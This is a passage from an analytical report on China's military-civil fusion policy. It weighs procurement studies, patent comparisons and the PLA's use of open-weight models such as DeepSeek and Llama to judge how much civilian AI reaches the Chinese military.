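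By April 2023 Kania thought that the "scope and scale" of fusion was "probably on track to exceed comparable American initiatives". In her testimony she cited a rapid-response unit, apparently modelled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, that had begun in Shenzhen and spread to Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi. The PLA Rocket Force had sponsored a contest in AI image recognition, and in 2020 the PLA's equipment department had run another for algorithms that could plan joint operations in a wargame. Kania still did not expect seamless integration, and she suspected that China's effort was more wasteful than Americans would tolerate.

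This is less of a reversal than it looks, because a government can run more programmes than its rival and get less integration from them, and nearly all of the 2023 evidence concerned programmes. But Kania observed that fusion had made more headway in emerging industries than in traditional arms production, and that a few very capable companies can matter more than the total number taking part. Both points apply to AI, and sceptics need to take them seriously. If the PLA can get good software from twenty companies, it hardly matters that 98 percent of the high-tech sector has never sold it anything.

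### Ding's comparison with the United States

Until recently nobody had compared the two countries systematically. Ding attempted it in an unpublished 2025 paper, which was under review in February 2026, using indicators for different channels of integration. Overall, he estimated that the United States was nearly three times as integrated as China. That would put China at a little over a third of the American level, within the range of the untraceable Chinese estimate.

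Patents cite earlier inventions, so a defence patent that cites many civilian ones probably draws on a lot of civilian technology. Ding found that American defence patents cited an average of 9.3 civilian patents each, compared with 2.9 for Chinese ones. About 1 percent of American companies supplied the defence sector, compared with under 0.1 percent of Chinese companies. However, China was level or ahead in the rates at which laboratories transfer their technology, which fits its decades-long policy focus on moving military technology into civilian use.

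Estimates of China's fusion investment can depend heavily on how analysts discount a single headline figure. CNAS counted more than 35 Chinese funds dedicated to fusion since 2015, with an anticipated total of 68.5 billion dollars over several years. Ding starts from 17.5 billion dollars a year and divides it by four three times, which reduces it to about 4.4 billion, then 1.1 billion, and finally roughly 270 million, compared with the 4 billion dollars that a single US programme provides.

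There are good reasons to discount the Chinese figure heavily. Cheung and Hagt found that many government funds missed their fundraising targets. Local funds often had to invest locally, where there were too few suitable projects, and the officials who ran them preferred established firms to start-ups. CNAS reported signs that some fusion funds had not spent what they raised, or had never held as much as they claimed. Some of the money may have gone back to the state-owned arms industry.

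The three cuts of three-quarters each are a rough judgement, and because they multiply, small changes to them make a large difference. If each step left half of the money instead of a quarter, the result would be about 2.2 billion dollars, eight times Ding's figure. To reach the 4 billion of the American programme, each step would have to leave about 61 percent. The United States therefore leads on this indicator even under fairly generous assumptions, but the size of its lead depends heavily on them. The funds are also only one source of money. The PLA can buy AI directly from its equipment budget, which was 262 billion yuan, or roughly 40 billion dollars, in 2018.

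Ding's result fits his broader view of China. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through their economies than from inventing it first. Ding thinks China is much weaker at spreading technology than its research output suggests. Poor movement of technology between civilian companies and the military would be an example. The theory makes his finding more plausible but is not separate evidence for it.

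The comparison has serious limits as a guide to military AI. Some of the Chinese data are old and may not reflect any effects of the changes since 2020. The two countries' figures do not always measure the same thing. Patent citations are a particular problem because American applicants must by law disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of, which tends to lengthen their citation lists. Most Chinese defence patents are secret. The PLA declassified about 3,000 of them in 2017, but Cheung and Hagt warned that this selection might not be representative.

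None of the indicators is specific to AI, either. A patent for a ship's engine counts as much as one for a targeting algorithm, and a PLA institute's use of a downloaded open-weight model would not be counted. Ding's comparison is good evidence that the American defence economy as a whole is better integrated, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much civilian AI the PLA uses.

### American AI companies and the Pentagon

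When CNAS compared the two countries in 2021, its American examples were Amazon and Microsoft competing for a Pentagon cloud contract and Google pursuing other defence work after leaving Project Maven. Since then the Pentagon has also turned to the developers of the most advanced AI models. In July 2025 it announced agreements worth up to 200 million dollars each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies dealt directly with the department rather than supplying parts to a contractor several tiers above them.

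The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's restrictions on military use complicates the claim that the United States integrates more, but it arose because the company and the military were already working closely enough for the terms to matter, and the Pentagon had agreements with three other developers. American integration in AI depends on companies' consent, so it is less secure than one might assume from the number of contracts. It also means that the Pentagon's suppliers have chosen the work, and China has spent years trying to attract more such suppliers through its fusion policy.

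## What the Chinese military buys, from whom, and what it gets

Procurement records are the best public evidence of who supplies the PLA with AI. The PLA and the state arms makers publish requests for goods and services, and later notices naming the winners. CSET has published three studies based on these documents since 2021.

### The first count

In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) made the first systematic attempt to identify the Chinese military's AI contracts. They started with 66,207 records published between April and November 2020, including 18,354 public contract awards for equipment. A search for words such as "unmanned" and "intelligent" produced 523 candidates, and after reading them they kept 343, or 1.9 percent of the public equipment contracts. Their definition of AI was broad enough to include off-the-shelf drones and automatic weather monitoring.

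The study identified 273 suppliers, of which 166, or 61 percent, were private companies. About a quarter were subsidiaries of state-owned companies and 9 percent were universities. Most of the private companies had fewer than 50 employees, and two-thirds had opened since 2010. No supplier won more than four contracts. Unlike Alibaba or Tencent, the typical private supplier was a small specialist company in a local innovation park and depended on orders from police bureaus, PLA units and arms conglomerates.

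The largest buyer in the sample was CASC, a state-owned maker of missiles and spacecraft, with 82 contracts. The PLA's five service branches together awarded 188. Some private AI was therefore going to conglomerates such as CASC, which may or may not have passed it on to the PLA.

The 2021 study credits military-civil fusion with helping the PLA buy commercial technology, although its lead author, Ryan Fedasiuk, is often called a sceptic about the policy. As evidence, the study notes that many suppliers had received equipment, staff, information or capital from the state, and that some called themselves "military-civil fusion enterprises". This shows that the state supported these companies, but not that they would have refused to sell to the PLA without that support.

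The contracts with published prices totaled 49 million dollars, but Fedasiuk and colleagues thought the PLA probably spent more than 1.6 billion dollars a year on AI, about as much as the US military. Their estimate is close to the 1.9 percent share multiplied by the PLA's entire equipment budget, as they report it. If they calculated it that way, they assumed that AI contracts are as large on average as other equipment contracts, which seems unlikely because the others include ships and aircraft.

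Much of the technology was also foreign. PLA units and arms makers bought systems that used Nvidia and Xilinx processors, and sometimes bought the chips themselves through intermediaries. Researchers at China's industry ministry estimated that imports supplied more than 90 percent of the country's high-end chips. One supplier to CASC, Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, mainly distributed American and Japanese measuring instruments. Only 22 of the 273 suppliers were on a US export control or sanctions list. Small private companies were useful to the PLA partly because foreign sellers had no reason to recognize them.

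### Who won the contracts in 2023 and 2024

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, analyzed a much larger sample of 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The PLA was the buyer in most cases. They counted 3,789 bidders and 1,560 winners, and looked closely at the 338 organizations that won at least twice. Where they could, they credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations. They call a company a nontraditional vendor if it does not report state ownership.

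| Repeat winners | Organizations | Contracts | Known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | just over 400 (estimated from their other figures) | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Both camps can cite these numbers. Those who expect the old monopolies to absorb the AI budget can point to the state-owned companies, which were about one in eight of the repeat winners but took 63 percent of the money. Their average contract was more than four times as large as a nontraditional vendor's. CETC, the state electronics conglomerate, won 90 contracts. Eleven of the fifteen most successful organizations were state companies or research bodies with defence ties, and only one nontraditional vendor won as many as 20 contracts.

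However, nontraditional vendors won more contracts than either of the other groups, and they sold more than components. PIESAT, a satellite-data company listed in Shanghai, won $573,000 for a big-data analysis and AI system. Others supplied translation software, decision aids and drone simulators. This is compatible with Ding's finding that very few Chinese companies supply the defence sector.

The split also leaves out about 148 million dollars of the 535.5 million in known value across all 2,857 notices. That money went to organizations that won only once, which McFaul and colleagues did not classify. If all of them were private companies, the nontraditional vendors' total would reach its upper limit of about 249 million dollars, slightly more than the state companies' total. The real figure is probably lower.

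Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, almost the same rate as state companies (63 percent). McFaul and colleagues take this as a challenge to the idea that state companies face little competition, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the success rates cover only organizations that had won at least twice. That excludes more than 2,200 bidders that never won anything. Each notice also lists no more than three bidders.

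Nontraditional vendors are not always independent. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, and helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies say about themselves, and expect that many of the vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state.

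Civilian universities were also suppliers. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which ASPI rates as low risk, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles perceive their surroundings. These were development contracts with a fairly obvious military use, and foreign partners who checked only ASPI's rating would have missed them.

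It is hard to say how much of this is due to fusion policy. Of the 243 nontraditional vendors, 73 were founded from 2015 to 2017, when Xi was making fusion a national strategy, but Chinese technology start-ups of every kind were also booming in those years. McFaul and colleagues leave the question open. The 2020 sample can't be used as a baseline because that study included one-time winners and classified companies differently. The rise in the private share from 61 percent of suppliers to 72 percent of repeat winners may therefore not reflect a real change.

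The notices also exclude classified purchases, and some from early 2023 are missing. Their total value is tiny compared with a Chinese military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of notices grew from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although the study that counted them gives 16 percent.

### A drone from outside the conglomerates

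Sichuan Tengden, a nontraditional vendor, comes close to passing Cheung and Hagt's test of whether a private company has acted as lead integrator of a major weapon system. It makes the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, and sold it to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe the sale as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

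Tengden's founder had been deputy director and deputy chief engineer of a Chengdu fighter design institute owned by AVIC, the state aircraft conglomerate, and had helped design the J-10 and FC-1 fighters. The company opened in 2016 and soon received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. The founder was using provincial money to compete with the state conglomerates, which is roughly what the fusion policy was meant to encourage. But the company's expertise came from the state arms industry, so its drone does little to show whether the PLA can draw on companies that grew up in civilian markets.

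The TB-001 also provides little evidence about AI, because a drone of this kind is mainly an aircraft with sensors and weapons. Tengden's six AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024 are a separate and smaller business. The TB-001 is good evidence that the conglomerates' monopoly on whole systems is no longer complete, but one medium-sized drone is a much smaller change than a privately built fighter or warship would be.

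### What the PLA asks for

Award notices name the winners but often give few details about the product. The PLA's requests for proposals are more detailed. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of these requests from 2023 and 2024, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

The PLA wants software that helps commanders make decisions, partly to compensate for what it sees as weaknesses in its officer corps. It has requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and tools to predict the course of international events from news and other public data. Many requests concerned finding US naval forces on and under the sea, or countering American satellites. The PLA also asked for systems that recognize people by their faces or gait, and for tools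 that produce and detect deepfakes.

Most of the projects had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and prototyping quickly. They also think it described sensitive needs openly to reach commercial companies that had never worked for it. Zi Yang's complaint that secrecy keeps private suppliers away may therefore be less true of AI than of other defence work.

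A request shows demand, but the supplier may fail or never appear. None of the 9,000 requests was for a major weapon system. A six-month deadline suits a demonstration or an adaptation of existing software, but it would be very short for a tool that has to work with classified data and survive jamming. We can't tell from the requests whether the PLA is learning fast from many cheap trials, as American reformers have long urged the Pentagon to do, or collecting prototypes that no unit ever uses.

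### Models that anyone can download

Since 2024 the PLA has also been able to use Chinese companies' open-weight models, which can match all but the best American systems at many tasks. A military unit can run these models on its own computers without telling the developer.

Sunny Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is very few for a procurement platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi province that is cleared for classified work. Its servers run mainly on Huawei processors and AI chips.

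*China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) describes more recent examples from a November 2026 report by the House select committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee. The committees found an October 2024 notice that called for GLM, a model family from the Beijing company Zhipu, on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command information system that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May it sought four Chinese model families to help write software and build AI agents on a network with no internet connection. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range and requested help with "intelligent attack". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

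Other uses are more ordinary. INDSR's *2025 中共政軍發展評估報告* (2025), an annual assessment from a Taiwanese defence research institute, mentions the use of DeepSeek in managing PLA hospitals. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) treats the PLA's non-combat use of DeepSeek as a success for fusion, but a hospital in any country could install the same model in the same way.

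The PLA has also used American models this way. INDSR reports that the PLA built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's open model Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorized, but it could not take the model back. The PLA did not need China's fusion policy to get Llama, and the policy had no power over Meta. If the PLA can adapt a model against the developer's terms, its use of DeepSeek's models is poor evidence that DeepSeek is cooperating.

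Zhipu said the US Commerce Department had no factual basis for placing it on an export blacklist in January 2025, and Alibaba denies any military connection in its lawsuit. Both statements could be true even if every procurement notice is genuine, because a company that publishes a model doesn't necessarily know who runs it.

The best evidence of a closer relationship concerns Zhipu. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited its headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the company and the unit, but did not say what the visitors discussed. A developer could offer the PLA more than a download does, such as retraining a model on military data or giving early access to the next one.

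Such help will matter more if the best Chinese models stop being public. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to let companies release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones for security, and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. In July 2026 CNAS (2026) cited a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to discuss curbing foreign access to their top models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If they are closed, other armed forces could no longer simply copy what the PLA uses, and the PLA would need the developers' cooperation to get them. Fusion could help a lot with that, though it does little for the PLA's access to open models.

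Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and PLA researchers say that DeepSeek's efficiency lets them use less advanced Huawei chips. Training is harder without American hardware. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was using Chinese language models trained on US-designed processors and was also trying to buy advanced American chips. Gregory Allen, who worked on military AI at the Pentagon, argues in *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026) that such chips could threaten American military superiority. Export controls might slow the next generation of Chinese models, but the PLA can keep using the ones it has already downloaded.

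### From contract to working system

Chinese specialists are often less impressed by the PLA's AI efforts than foreign readers of its procurement notices are. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The experts who wrote them worried that the PLA collects and manages its data badly, and that an enemy could disrupt the networks and sensors on which AI depends. They also worried about weak testing and whether commanders could trust the results.

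Bresnick's sources were writing before DeepSeek became widely known, and better models have since solved some, but not all, of the problems of that period. PLA specialists quoted by Cheung and Lau wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek's large R1 model was too big for small autonomous vehicles. The more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce on a stressed network, and that the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. DeepSeek has released newer models since, so these faults may be out of date, but each new model has to be tested again.

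Claims of success need the same care. In 2021 Chinese media reported that an AI system had beaten a leading PLA pilot in a simulated dogfight. PLA and defence-industry researchers have published target-recognition systems with more than 80 percent accuracy, many of them trained on overhead images of stationary targets. INDSR describes a military 5G network, developed with the state company China Mobile, that could connect more than 10,000 robots once deployed. None of these examples shows what a combat unit can do in bad weather against an enemy jamming its signals.

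Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, shares Stokes's concern about a shortage of skilled staff, and adds that the PLA's centralized command may keep it from using decision aids well. Fusion can ease the shortage if companies lend engineers to the PLA. It can't do much about centralized command, because a private supplier has no say in how much freedom a PLA general gives subordinates.

The public record could also understate what the PLA has in service. The PLA and its arms makers had classified about a quarter of the records in the 2020 sample as confidential or secret, and Fedasiuk and colleagues thought that the most important AI projects for command and control were probably classified. The lack of a publicly confirmed combat system is therefore only weak evidence that the PLA has none.
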